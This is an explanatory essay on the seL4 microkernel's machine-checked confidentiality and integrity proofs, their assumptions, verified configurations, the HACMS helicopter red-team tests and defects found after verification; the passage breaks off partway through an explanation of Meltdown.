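Both runs in this definition have the same number of steps, and since they agree on Sched, the same partitions run in the same order. The definition therefore never compares a run in which partition 2 had a turn with a run in which it didn't.

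Classical noninterference compares a run with a version that omits every action that is not allowed to influence the observer, and requires that the observer can't tell the two apart. In 2004, von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* introduced nonleakage for systems where the secret is the data and not the fact that something happened. The motivating case was an Infineon smart-card processor whose master encryption key had to stay inside the chip, but it didn't matter whether outsiders could observe the chip's actions. Combining nonleakage with noninterference gives a stronger property, which von Oheimb called noninfluence.

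The weaker property suits seL4 because each partition can already work out from the fixed schedule how many ticks the others have had. A partition still cannot learn what the others did with their ticks. Steps in this model carry no labels, so everything about a step is recorded in the contents of partitions, which nonleakage protects.

The theory paper shows that seL4 nearly satisfies noninfluence, which additionally requires a step to leave a partition completely unchanged if the running partition is not allowed to inform it. This condition holds for every ordinary partition in seL4 and fails for Sched only because the clock advances during other partitions' steps.

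In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared eleven verified systems and found that they use four different kinds of specification, all called "noninterference". They classed only seL4 and a set of applications called Ironclad under nonleakage. Their rule of thumb is that a designer needs classical noninterference if an adversary must not find out whether another process has allocated memory. Nonleakage is the more natural choice if only the contents of the memory need protection.

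### Why checking single steps is enough

Nobody can check runs of every length one by one, so the proof uses an unwinding condition, which is about one step. Let R be the partition running in state s, and let s′ and t′ be states that one step leads to from s and t:

> If same(P, s, t) and same(Sched, s, t) hold, and same(R, s, t) also holds whenever R → P, then same(P, s′, t′) holds.

What P contains after a step can depend only on what P and Sched contained before it, and on what the running partition contained if the policy lets information flow from that partition to P.

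To see why this is enough, suppose s and t look the same to every partition in sources(n + 1, s, P), and let Q be any partition in the smaller set sources(n, s′, P). Q is also in the larger set, so s and t look the same to Q. If R → Q, then R is in the larger set by the definition of sources, so s and t look the same to R too. The unwinding condition therefore applies to Q and gives same(Q, s′, t′).

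This holds for every Q in the smaller set, so the same argument applies from s′ and t′ with one step fewer to go. Applying the condition to Sched shows that the same domain also has its turn at each step in both runs. After n + 1 steps the set has shrunk to {P}, and the final states look the same to P.

In 2012, Murray and colleagues proved that the unwinding condition, which concerns single steps, is equivalent to nonleakage. The team could therefore prove the condition instead of proving nonleakage directly, without weakening the result. Later work on timing extends the same condition to hardware state such as caches.

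### The cases

The proof of the condition splits according to who is running and who is observing. For the two-partition example there are nine combinations:

| Running | Partition 1 observes | Partition 2 observes | Sched observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition 1 | Flow allowed | Flow allowed | Scheduler case |
| Partition 2 | **Flow forbidden** | Flow allowed | Scheduler case |
| Sched | Flow allowed | Flow allowed | Flow allowed |

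The policy exists to stop information flowing from partition 2 to partition 1, and this case is easy to prove. Partition 2 runs with key 0000 in one state and 1111 in the other, so its programs may do completely different things. But integrity guarantees that nothing labelled S1 changes in either run. Therefore s′ looks like s to partition 1, s looks like t, and t looks like t′, which means that s′ and t′ also look the same to partition 1.

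This argument works for any policy because Murray and colleagues defined the arrows so that if there is none from R to P, R can't affect any label in P's extent. The rest of the argument follows from integrity.

When Sched is the observer and an ordinary partition takes a step, the clock is the only part of Sched that changes. This case is simple in the merged machine because the clock advances to the next tick in both runs. In the small-step machine, the proof would have failed here for the partition that revoked ten capabilities in one run and a thousand in the other.

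Most of the work went into the flows that the policy allows. Partition 1 may pass information to itself, but the team had to show that this flow can't include partition 2's key. Suppose that partition 1 makes the same system call in two states that agree on everything labelled S1 but differ in the key. The team had to prove that partition 1 gets the same result in both. A kernel that copied the key into partition 1's registers would fail, because the registers would hold 0000 in one run and 1111 in the other. For most system calls, it was enough to show that the kernel reads only state inside the caller's extent.

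Sched's steps include the switch from partition 2 to partition 1. Just before the switch, the processor's registers can hold partition 2's values, possibly including the key. The proof had to show that none of these values remain when partition 1 starts. It had to show the same for everything else the partitions share, such as the idle thread. On ARM processors, seL4 also kept a fixed page of memory, the globals frame, that all threads shared and the kernel rewrote for each new thread. Any of partition 2's data left in that page would have been a storage channel.

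### Automating the comparison of two runs

The proof that secrets do not flow through stored state must consider two runs of each kernel function together, whereas an ordinary proof about a program considers one run at a time. In 2012, Murray and colleagues described a method that uses existing tools for most of the proof work.

The proof shows that if a kernel function f starts in two states that look the same and satisfy some precondition, then f returns the same value in both runs and leaves two states that still look the same. Statements of this form are easy to combine. If the kernel runs f and then g, and f returned the same value both times, then both runs execute g with the same input, so f and g can be proved separately. A similar rule handles loops, provided that both runs leave the loop at the same time.

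The team already had a tool that applied rules like these to ordinary proofs about the kernel, and it worked here unchanged. By the time of the 2012 paper, they had proved confidentiality for 98% of the functions in the specification in under 15 person-months. The work went so quickly because most kernel functions never read anything secret.

### Sending a signal without learning about the receiver

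The method fails when the kernel reads secret state that it must not reveal. The main example is partition 1 signaling the notification object (the papers call it an asynchronous endpoint) in partition 2.

The notification object has the label S2, so it is outside partition 1's extent. But to deliver a signal, the kernel must check whether a thread is waiting on the object and, if so, wake it. A Trojan in partition 2 could exploit this by waiting on the object when a bit of the key is 1 and not waiting when it is 0. If partition 1 could notice any difference after sending its signal, it would learn the bit, and the policy would fail to keep notifications one-way.

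In the two runs, the kernel reads different values from the object and so executes different code. The usual rule doesn't apply because it requires f to return the same value both times. The team needed a more general rule that compares two different computations, f and f′, and allows their return values to differ as long as they satisfy a stated relation. A person has to work out that relation.

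Murray and colleagues then went through every internal state the notification object could be in and proved that the sender sees the same effects in all of them. They describe these proofs as among the most challenging of the project. The fixed schedule matters here too, because without it a newly woken thread in partition 2 might take over the processor from partition 1, which would reveal that the thread had been waiting.

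### How refinement can destroy secrecy

The proof so far covers only the abstract specification, but the kernel is written in C. Refinement carried the integrity result down to the C code without further work, but it can fail to preserve confidentiality.

Suppose the specification of some system call is "return any number", which does not depend on the key. If the C code returns the key, the refinement proof still goes through, because the key is a number and the specification allows any number. The code then reveals the key even though it correctly implements a specification that seems to reveal nothing.

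Integrity doesn't have this problem because it only forbids certain outcomes, and every outcome of the C code is one the specification already allows. Secrecy depends on comparing outcomes between two runs. When the specification allows "any number", the set of possible results is the same for both keys, but the C code can still produce a different result for each key.

The unwinding condition avoids the trap by requiring every possible outcome from s to look the same as every possible outcome from t, even when s and t are the same state. So if one state has two possible next states, no partition may be able to tell them apart. "Return any number" fails this condition because the caller can tell 5 from 6.

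Any specification that passes this test stays secure under refinement. Each step of the C code is also a step of the specification, so if all pairs of the specification's steps pass the test, all pairs of the C code's steps do too.

The proof required the team to remove all the nondeterminism that programs could see. The specification had plenty of it, such as the scheduler's free choice among ready threads. Murray and colleagues found several places where the kernel made a visible choice using data that existed in the C code but not in the specification. Each was a potential storage channel until somebody checked where the data came from. They added the missing detail to the specification, then re-established the correctness and integrity proofs for the new version. Some nondeterminism remains, such as how the kernel numbers address spaces internally, but the kernel never reveals it to programs.

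This strictness also rules out leaks through the kernel's internal data, much of which the specification omits. If the kernel let the omitted data influence anything a program can see, the specification would have to allow several visible outcomes, and the proof would fail. The theorem therefore also covers leaks through the C kernel's raw memory, which the specification doesn't describe byte by byte.

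### The theorem and what it cost

The final theorem is that seL4's C code has the nonleakage property if the root task leaves behind a state that meets four conditions:

- The kernel's invariants hold.
- The access-control policy matches the state and is well-formed for every subject.
- All interrupts except the timer's are off.
- No partition can destroy a communication channel that crosses a partition border.

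The last two conditions restrict the configuration to close channels that the team discovered during the proof. The only changes to the C code were the new partition scheduler and one minor edit that simplified verification.

The proof took 21 months and about 51 person-months of work:

| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Adding the partition scheduler | 2 |
| Making the specification more deterministic | 23 |
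| Information-flow proofs | 26 |
| **Total** | **51** |

The information-flow proofs are 27,756 lines of Isabelle, excluding blank lines and comments. That count also excludes the changes to the specification and the repairs to the older proofs.

The proof took 51 person-months, about five times the ten that Sewell and colleagues estimated for the integrity proof and about a fifth of the 20.5 person-years that the correctness proof took. Nearly half of that time went into removing nondeterminism, which the team would not have needed to do if they had worked on the C code directly. They still think they made the right choice, because they estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years, even with the integrity proof already finished.

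Murray and colleagues acknowledge that only the code changes made seL4 more secure. The proof itself gave people much better evidence about how secure the kernel was.

### Two other kernels with information-flow proofs

INTEGRITY-178B is a commercial real-time operating system from Green Hills Software, first sold for use in aircraft. *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel* (Richards, 2010) describes its information-flow proof. The proof uses a graph that lists, for each piece of the system's state, which other pieces can influence its next value. The theorem is that the system behaves identically if each piece is computed from only the inputs listed for it. A graph in which everything depends on everything would satisfy this trivially, so the theorem is useful only if the graph rules out some dependencies.

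Like the seL4 model, the INTEGRITY-178B model uses oracles for interrupts and treats one pass of the scheduling loop as a single step. The main difference is that a machine-checked proof connects seL4's model to the real code, whereas the INTEGRITY-178B team wrote their model by hand to resemble the C code as closely as possible, and people then compared the two. If they missed a discrepancy, or if somebody later changed the code and not the model, the proof would be about a different kernel.

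Reviewers of INTEGRITY-178B examined its hardware-specific C and assembly code by hand, while the seL4 proof assumes that about 450 lines of assembly are correct. INTEGRITY-178B also received a certificate in September 2008 under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, at a grade just above the second highest of seven levels.

Costanzo, Shao and Gu, in *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs*, extended their proof to a lower level of code than either. Their 2016 proof covers all of mCertiKOS, a small kernel from Yale with around 3,000 lines of C and 354 lines of assembly. It uses a verified compiler, so the guarantee applies to the assembly program that runs. They used the same ban on visible nondeterminism as seL4. The security proof is 6,285 lines long, but the task was simpler. A process runs until it yields the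 processor, and the team disabled communication between processes, so the proof had no equivalent of the one-way signal.

mCertiKOS already had a proof of functional correctness, and it still leaked. When a process created a child, the kernel gave the child the lowest unused ID number. A process could create a child, let others run, create a second child, and then work out from the gap between the two IDs how many children the others had created in the meantime. The kernel did exactly what its specification required, and the specification contained a storage channel. Costanzo and colleagues closed it by giving each process its own range of IDs for its children.

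Costanzo and colleagues also found a leak in the assembly code. The x86 register CR2 holds the address that caused the most recent page fault, and the kernel didn't clear it when switching between processes, so an address private to one process could influence the next. They argue that the seL4 proof could not have caught this kind of bug, because the proof uses too abstract a machine model and leaves out the assembly code. This is a fair criticism of the method, although they don't report any such bug in seL4.

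The mCertiKOS proof, like seL4's, does not cover timing. It also merges everything that other processes do between two turns of a process into one large step. Real x86 processors have an instruction that reads a counter of elapsed clock cycles, and a process could use it to measure how long the others ran. The mCertiKOS model omits this instruction, so the theorem does not apply to any program that uses it.

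## The assumptions on which the proofs rest

If a real system doesn't meet the assumptions of a machine-checked proof, the theorem is still true, but it may not apply to that system. Murray and colleagues wrote some of the assumptions for seL4 into the confidentiality theorem, as conditions on the state that the root task leaves behind. Others concern things outside the logic, such as the compiler and the processor.

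Any proof of this kind also assumes that the axioms of its logic are consistent and that Isabelle checked it correctly. *What the Proofs Assume*, the official list of assumptions from the seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions instead.

### Conditions on the starting state

The access-control policy must match the machine's initial state. If the root task leaves partition 1 with a stray capability to partition 2's private memory, neither the integrity theorem nor the confidentiality theorem applies.

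The seL4 team has partly replaced this assumption with a proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes capDL, a language in which developers write down how capabilities should be distributed. When the machine boots, a user-level program sets up the system from that description, and a proof shows that the result conforms to it. People still have to check that the description is what they want. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, only one configuration, for 32-bit Arm, has this proof. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, has started on a version for 64-bit Arm.

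The theorem's remaining conditions stop partitions from using two kernel features that leak information. The first is object deletion. The kernel destroys an object when somebody deletes the last capability to it, so the effect of deleting a capability depends on whether anyone else still has one to the same object.

In the two-partition example, both partitions have a capability to the shared page. A Trojan in partition 2 could send a 1 by deleting its capability or a 0 by keeping it. Partition 1 then deletes its own capability. If the Trojan sent a 1, this was the last capability to the page, so the kernel destroys the page; otherwise, the kernel removes only the capability. If partition 1 can detect whether the kernel destroyed the page, it has received a bit from partition 2, which the policy forbids.

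This problem came up very early in the proof, and the team had not explicitly considered it before. Murray and colleagues solved it without changing the kernel. During setup, the root task creates an extra CNode that no partition can access and fills it with a copy of every capability that crosses a partition border. Nobody can delete the copies, so no partition ever holds the last capability to a shared object. The team proved that this closes the channel, and that the condition stays true once the root task has established it. Connections between partitions are therefore permanent, which is unavoidable because taking down a one-way connection would signal both ends.

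The other feature is interrupt delivery. A device raises an interrupt when it needs attention, and the kernel normally passes it to the device's driver. seL4 doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. An interrupt can arrive in any partition's time slice, so a Trojan that controls a device could send a signal by choosing whether the device interrupts partition 1.

Murray and colleagues require the root task to leave all interrupts off except the timer's, which only the kernel receives, instead of rewriting the kernel's interrupt code. The root task does this by never giving a partition a capability for handling interrupts. Drivers must therefore poll, repeatedly reading a device's registers to check for events. The team points out that polling is common in separation kernels, which are small kernels built to keep partitions apart. But a driver can poll only during its own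 partition's slice, so a network packet that arrives just after the slice ends must wait for the partition's next slice.

The integrity theorem needs neither restriction. A system whose drivers use interrupts can still have the integrity guarantee, but the confidentiality theorem doesn't apply to it.

### From C code to machine code

The security proofs are about C code, so they originally assumed that the compiler and linker translate it correctly. Heiser (2026) points out in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* that GCC, the compiler the team uses, is hundreds of thousands of lines long and probably has bugs. Even a perfect compiler could cause problems, because the definition of C is ambiguous and the compiler might give a line a different meaning from the one used in the proofs. The kernel that runs would then differ from the one in the proofs, and any of the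 proved properties could fail.

In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the assumption that the compiler is correct for one version of the kernel. They used translation validation, which checks the compiler's output instead of the compiler. Their tools translate the binary into logic, using a formal specification of the processor's instructions. Automatic solvers then prove that the machine code behaves the way the correctness proof assumes the C code does. This proof fails if the compiler has made a mistake that changes that behaviour.

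The method works only with certain compiler settings and is available only for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, so users on 64-bit Arm and x86 still have to trust the compiler. Two of its tools, Z3 and SONOLAR, don't provide the same level of assurance as Isabelle, as the seL4 Foundation acknowledges.

### Code that people check by hand

About 340 lines of Arm assembly are outside the proof (450 in 2013), and other architectures have a similar amount. This code mainly handles entering and leaving the kernel and accessing hardware directly. A mistake in it could leave partition 2's values in a register when partition 1 starts running.

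The assembly also manages the caches and the TLB. The proof assumes that it does so correctly, and that the caches and the TLB don't affect what the kernel does. If the kernel took a page away from partition 1 but the old translation stayed in the TLB, partition 1 could keep using the page after the kernel had given it to partition 2. Both integrity and confidentiality would then fail.

Another 1,200 or so lines run only while the kernel boots. Both security theorems start from a state in which the kernel's invariants hold, and the boot code is supposed to produce that state. If it doesn't, proving that every later step preserves the invariants doesn't show that they ever hold. The team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to an executable specification, but no current verified configuration covers booting.

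The kernel uses virtual memory page tables to protect itself from programs and programs from each other, and the proof fully covers this. But page tables can also affect how the kernel accesses its own memory. The proof assumes that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The team justified this assumption by proving that the kernel meets a list of conditions. Isabelle can check that the kernel meets each condition, but not that the list is complete. If the team missed a condition, the kernel might write to a different memory location from the one in the model.

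Nobody has proved these assumptions for the current kernel. The evidence for them comes from manual review and testing, and small defects have turned up in this code over the years. Other research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, so the seL4 Foundation thinks all of this code can be verified in principle. The difficulty is combining the different methods in a single framework.

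### Hardware and devices

All the proofs assume that the processor does what its instruction set requires, which no proof about the kernel's code can establish. Arm and RISC-V now have formal specifications of their instruction sets, and translation validation uses them, but as Heiser notes, nothing guarantees that the chips match the specifications. Even a correct chip can misbehave because of radiation, overclocking or Rowhammer, an attack that accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. Murray and colleagues assumed a physically secured machine with trusted hardware, but physical security does not prevent Rowhammer, because an attacker can carry it out from software.

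A more common problem comes from the many devices that read and write memory on their own, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The page tables that confine programs don't apply to these devices, so they can overwrite any memory on the machine, including the kernel's.

If partition 1 has a network card with DMA, a malicious driver in that partition could make the card transmit the memory that holds partition 2's key. The processor would never make a forbidden access, and the kernel would still follow its specification.

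The proofs assume that DMA is off or that the devices using it behave correctly. In practice, they hold only if every device that uses DMA has a verified driver. On certain architectures, writing to a read-only device register can halt the whole system, so any driver that could do this must also be verified, or a verified component must check its accesses.

An obvious solution is an IOMMU (Arm calls it a System MMU), which gives devices their own page tables so that each can access only the memory it needs. In 2013, Murray and colleagues hoped that IOMMUs would let them relax the restriction, and Trustworthy Systems mentions work on this for Arm in an older list of assumptions. seL4 can now use IOMMUs on x86 and on several Arm boards, but no verified configuration takes them into account. Heiser writes that an IOMMU, together with the kernel's isolation, ensures that a Linux driver in a virtual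 machine can't compromise the rest of the system. That may be true, but it relies on unverified kernel code.

### One core

Lewis (2024) explains in *multikernel roadmap* that the proofs treat each kernel call as one indivisible step. This is reasonable on one core because seL4 turns interrupts off while the kernel is running. With two cores, one could change the kernel's data while the other was halfway through a call. For example, the kernel might check that a program has a capability and then act on that capability after the other core had deleted it.

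Running on two cores creates a further problem for the confidentiality proof, which assigns each step to the one partition that is running. Two partitions can then run at the same time, so a fixed order of turns no longer describes what happens.

seL4 does have a multicore version. According to the seL4 project's FAQ, it uses one big lock so that only one core can be in the kernel at a time. This version has no completed proof. Proofcraft is working on a different design, a static multikernel, in which each core runs its own separate instance of seL4. Programs can then use several cores while each instance stays close to the single-core kernel that the existing proofs describe. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules this project to finish in the third quarter of 2028. Until then, the proofs apply only to systems that use a single core.

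### What every partition may know

Some of the assumptions are decisions about what counts as a secret. The schedule is public to every partition, so the theorem doesn't rule out code in partition 1 detecting that partition 2 exists. When partition 1's turn starts, its code is also allowed to infer that the previous partition has used up its slice. Code in any partition is allowed to observe the passage of global time.

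The theorem doesn't help an operator who needs to hide any of this. Murray and colleagues say one could imagine a stronger kind of separation in which some partitions can't observe time, but it would need its own proof.

Confidentiality also holds only between partitions that have their own place in the schedule, not between threads in the same partition.

Until 2026, developers had to compile a fixed schedule into the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) introduced schedules that a system can load while it is running. Proofcraft, which wrote the implementation and the proof, gives the example of a system that uses long time slices while its virtual machines start up, then switches to shorter ones so that each partition can respond quickly.

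The theorem also assumes that timer interrupts keep arriving. Nonleakage compares two runs after the same number of completed steps. If a partition's step never ended, there would be nothing to compare, and the property would hold trivially. A timer interrupt always ends the step, which rules this out.

The proofs also assume that programs get all their information from the sources in the model, which are the processor's registers and the memory they have permission to read. If both partitions could use the same external disk, partition 2 could write the key to it and partition 1 could read the key back. This wouldn't appear in the model, which doesn't include the disk's contents. The root task has to set up the system so that partitions can't communicate through external devices.

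### State that the kernel never reads

Information can leak through stored state even when the proof holds. Murray and colleagues give the example of a developer who ports seL4 to a new processor with extra registers. The kernel never reads these registers, and the developer forgets to make the kernel clear them when it switches partitions. A Trojan in partition 2 can then write part of the key into one of the registers, and a spy in partition 1 can read it in the next slice.

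Isabelle could still accept the proof. The new register doesn't appear in the abstract specification, so two machine states that differ only in that register are the same state in the model. The register doesn't appear in the C code either, so it wouldn't make the refinement proof fail.

The proof does catch leaks through the kernel's own data, even data that the specification leaves out, because a program can see that data only through the kernel. In the example, however, the Trojan and the spy access the register directly.

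The proof therefore rules out only those storage channels that go through state in the specification, or through other state that the kernel reads and reveals. For other storage channels, someone has to check that the model matches the processor, and repeat the check for each new platform.

Costanzo and colleagues found a real leak of a similar kind in mCertiKOS, through the CR2 register. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixes a related defect in how seL4 handled the Arm register PAR_EL1, including in verified configurations. The model also leaves out the state of caches and branch predictors, although programs can read it only by measuring time.

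### An assumption known to be false

The seL4 Foundation lists the assumption that the hardware model captures all relevant information channels, and adds, "We know this not to be the case." Only the confidentiality proof depends on this assumption. A spy that measures how long its own memory accesses take doesn't change anything it isn't authorised to change, and the kernel still follows its specification, so integrity and functional correctness are unaffected.

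The exclusion of timing channels is better understood as a limit on what the theorem means than as an assumption that a careful designer could satisfy. Engineers can check whether a system uses DMA or more than one core, and they can choose a design that doesn't. They have much less choice about caches, which nearly all modern processors have. The Foundation holds that the proof remains valid, but that its conclusion applies only to the channels in the model. In practice, according to the Foundation, the proof covers all storage channels inside the kernel and no timing channels.

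### Which versions of seL4 have which proofs

Each proof applies to one particular combination of processor architecture and build options. *Verified Configurations* is the official list of these combinations, but it is behind on several entries. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for the real-time version on RISC-V in June 2026, and the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August. The list also omits the binary proof for RISC-V, which both the FAQ and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* report. With these corrections, the position in late 2026 is as follows:

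| Version of seL4 | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Real-time (MCS), 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | No | No | No |
| Real-time (MCS), 32-bit Arm | Design level only | No | No | No |
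| Multicore | No | No | No | No |

The 32-bit Arm version has the most complete set of proofs, including the one for system initialisation. But the full set applies to a configuration for the Sabre Lite board, without support for floating point or hypervisor mode (the processor mode for running virtual machines). Another 32-bit Arm configuration, which supports floating point, has only the proof of functional correctness.

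The new proof for 64-bit Arm matters because that architecture is widely used and its verified configuration includes both features. A designer can now have a confidentiality proof for a kernel that uses the processor's virtualization support to host Linux in a virtual machine, but has to trust the compiler.

The functional correctness proofs also differ in whether they cover the "fast path", a shortcut through the kernel for common messages. The Arm proofs cover it, but the x86 proof doesn't. The RISC-V proof of it is still in progress, according to the official list.

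Arm also has a much wider choice of hardware. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* names a proof configuration for all 27 physical Arm boards on its list, but for only one RISC-V board, the HiFive Unleashed. Some of these configurations have only the functional correctness proof.

Developers can check whether a piece of kernel code is part of the proof. The build process produces a single file containing all the C code for the chosen configuration, which the theorem prover reads. The FAQ suggests changing the source code and seeing whether this file changes. If the file stays the same, the code isn't in that configuration. If it changes, the kernel function has either a proof or an explicit assumption about it, unless the kernel never calls it. The assumptions cover functions that access the hardware and functions that run only at boot.

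The real-time version, called MCS (mixed-criticality systems), is for machines where safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones. It can limit how much processor time a task gets. For example, a network driver might get 2 microseconds out of every 10, which leaves 80% for everything else. Adding these limits required wide-ranging changes to the kernel, so the team had to redo much of the verification.

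Proofcraft is now porting the MCS correctness proof from RISC-V to 64-bit Arm. According to the roadmap, the verification of the C code should be complete in the third quarter of 2027. MCS doesn't yet have an integrity or confidentiality proof on any architecture. The FAQ nevertheless strongly recommends MCS for all new projects, whether or not they need real-time features.

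## What attacks, defects and hardware flaws have shown since

A proof covers everything that programs can do to a model of the machine, but the model's assumptions may be false on real hardware. Attacks and bug reports come from real machines, though each one tests only what somebody thought of trying. seL4 now has a fair amount of evidence from attacks and bug reports, and the best-known evidence comes from a helicopter.

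### A red team on board

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to build vehicles that could withstand cyberattacks. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the aircraft team had 18 million dollars and four and a half years. The researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

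DARPA also hired penetration testers (a "red team") to break into both aircraft, starting with the original software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, report that the quadcopter was trivial to compromise. The helicopter took less than an hour, because of configuration and memory errors in third-party components. According to Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the red team could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

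The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls its flight, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. The mission software was originally one large application on Linux. Boeing's engineers first moved all of it into a virtual machine on top of seL4, which added no security on its own, and then split it up. In the final version, the camera software had its own virtual machine with its own Linux. The code for communication, encryption and mission control ran in separate components directly on seL4. The camera's virtual machine could send data only to the mission manager.

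The red team tested the aircraft again after each of the programme's three 18-month phases. They had all the source code and documentation, and Fisher's *DARPA's HACMS Program* says they also sat in on design meetings. In the later tests, the researchers gave them root access to the camera partition's Linux to simulate an attack that had already succeeded.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew under attack with a safety pilot on board. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks from the flight tests, both of which failed. In one, a compromised maintenance device in the USB socket injected a virus, which tried to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission software and disable the camera. In the other, malicious camera software tried to change the helicopter's waypoints so that it would enter simulated forbidden airspace.

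The red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. In its final report, the team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" to a degree rarely seen even in finished products. DARPA later invited attendees of the DEF CON hacker conference to attack the quadcopter. They also failed, according to *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers*, a post on the seL4 forum.

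### How much of the helicopter had a proof

The integrity and confidentiality theorems did not apply to the kernel on either aircraft. Both aircraft ran Linux in a virtual machine, which requires a version of seL4 with hypervisor support, and in 2018 Klein and colleagues listed only a functional correctness proof for that version on Arm. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor. If Boeing kept it, the helicopter's kernel had no proof at all, because the first proof for x86 came in 2018.

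Outside the kernel, only parts of the system were verified. The researchers had proofs for the generated code behind one type of connection between components, and for a model of the program that sets up the partitions. Most of the tool that built the final system was unverified. Engineers wrote the communication and encryption code in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors, but nobody proved that it worked correctly. The network code was ordinary C. The flight computer ran VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system, which the team accepted because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world.

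Fisher, who conceived the programme, writes that the researchers proved system-wide properties, such as protection against unauthenticated messages. Klein and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the connection between their proofs and the security analysis of the whole system was still informal. Their account fits the details better, since much of the system-level reasoning was about models of the architecture.

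HACMS is therefore good evidence for building a system out of isolated parts on a small kernel, but only indirect evidence for the theorems. The sample is also small, since one hired team tested two aircraft in limited time. The researchers excluded radio jamming and stolen credentials from the start. In the published accounts, the attackers tried to take over or disable something, which is a question of integrity. Neither Klein and colleagues nor Cofer and colleagues describe anyone trying to recover an encryption key by timing the cache, so we can't tell from the results whether that would have worked.

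### Defects found after verification

The release notes are a less flattering record than the flight tests, but a more informative one. seL4's notes for version 13 (2024), its notes for version 14 (2025) and the seL4 Foundation's notes for version 16 list seven defects as security-relevant:

| Fixed in | Defect | Where it lay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Interrupt for a virtual processor that has no thread | Unverified configuration: multicore Arm with virtual machines | Kernel crash |
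| 13 | Cache operation on a page without write access | Unverified configuration: 64-bit Arm without hypervisor mode | Kernel crash |
| 13 | Cleared memory not written back to RAM | Cache handling on Arm, which the proofs assume is correct | Old contents still readable by bypassing the cache |
| 14 | Wrong records for virtual processors | Unverified configuration: x86 with virtual machines | Kernel crash |
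| 16 | Cache operation on a page that is no longer mapped | Cache handling, including in verified 32-bit Arm configurations | Kernel crash |
| 16 | Mishandled failure when entering a virtual machine | Unverified configuration: 64-bit x86 with virtual machines | Attacker's code runs in kernel mode |
| 16 | Register PAR_EL1 not switched correctly | Context switching, including in verified Arm configurations | One thread can overwrite another's value |

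None of the seven was in C code with a finished proof, but two undermined guarantees that users of a verified kernel would have relied on.

In every release before version 16, a program could crash a verified 32-bit Arm kernel, even though the correctness proof implies that the kernel never crashes. The program had to map a page, unmap it in a particular way, and then request a cache operation on it. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still mapped, so the hardware raised a fault inside the kernel and the whole system went down. Many systems never give their components the necessary capabilities, but any program with Untyped memory can create them, and partitions normally have some Untyped memory. In the two-partition example, partition 1 could have stopped the whole machine.

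The PAR_EL1 defect let one guest operating system change another's register value if the timing was right. Proofcraft had finished the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm in 2025, so for more than a year this was possible on a kernel with an integrity theorem. The theorem did not rule out the defect because it assumes that context switching works.

The first such case came much earlier. In their 2013 paper, Murray and colleagues warned that their confidentiality proof could miss a storage channel through hardware state that the kernel never reads. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report in *BP* that Anna Lyons found one within a month after the warning was written, on the same platform for which the kernel had been verified.

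Arm processors have a pair of instructions for updating shared data safely. The first reads a value and sets a marker. The second writes only if the marker is still set, and reports whether it succeeded. seL4 did not clear the marker when it switched threads, so a Trojan could leave it set or unset and a spy could detect which by attempting a write. The researchers then proved properties of a detailed model of the Arm instruction set to check whether they had missed any other state of this kind.

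Until version 9, seL4 checked a request to change a thread's priority against that thread's own limit, not the limit of the thread that authorised the change. According to the version 9 release notes (2018), an attacker might exploit this by tricking a more privileged program into making the request. This was a design flaw, which a correctness proof can't reveal. Version 13 stopped programs on RISC-V from accessing registers that the kernel needs for its timer interrupts. The confidentiality theorem depends on those interrupts. The boot code has also had faults, including errors in how it read the firmware's hardware tables on x86, which version 16 fixed.

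Work on new proofs has also exposed defects in code already in use. Several of the problems fixed in version 16 were found during work on the real-time version. During the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm, Ryan Barry found that the kernel could undo a program's changes to the timer registers of a virtual processor. The functional correctness proof for that version was already complete, so either the specification allowed this behaviour or the fault was in hardware code that the proof assumes is correct.

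This pattern suggests that proof makes a difference, although the comparison isn't entirely fair. The unverified configurations include x86, virtual machines and multiple cores, which are harder to get right. The record also contains only problems that somebody noticed, and nobody fixed the crash on verified 32-bit Arm until 2026.

### Meltdown and Spectre

The two best-known hardware attacks became public on 3 January 2018, according to Microsoft's *KVA Shadow* (2018). One of them, Meltdown, let programs read kernel memory. Operating systems commonly kept the kernel's memory in every program's page tables, marked as off limits. If a program on a vulnerable processor reads such an address, the processor raises a fault, but it may already have run the next few instructions using the forbidden value. It discards their results, but not their effects on the cache. For example, if the forbidden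 byte is 83 and the next instruction uses it to choose a table entry, entry 83 is loaded into the cache. The attacker then times a read of each of the table's 256 entries and learns the byte because entry 83 is faster to read than the others.

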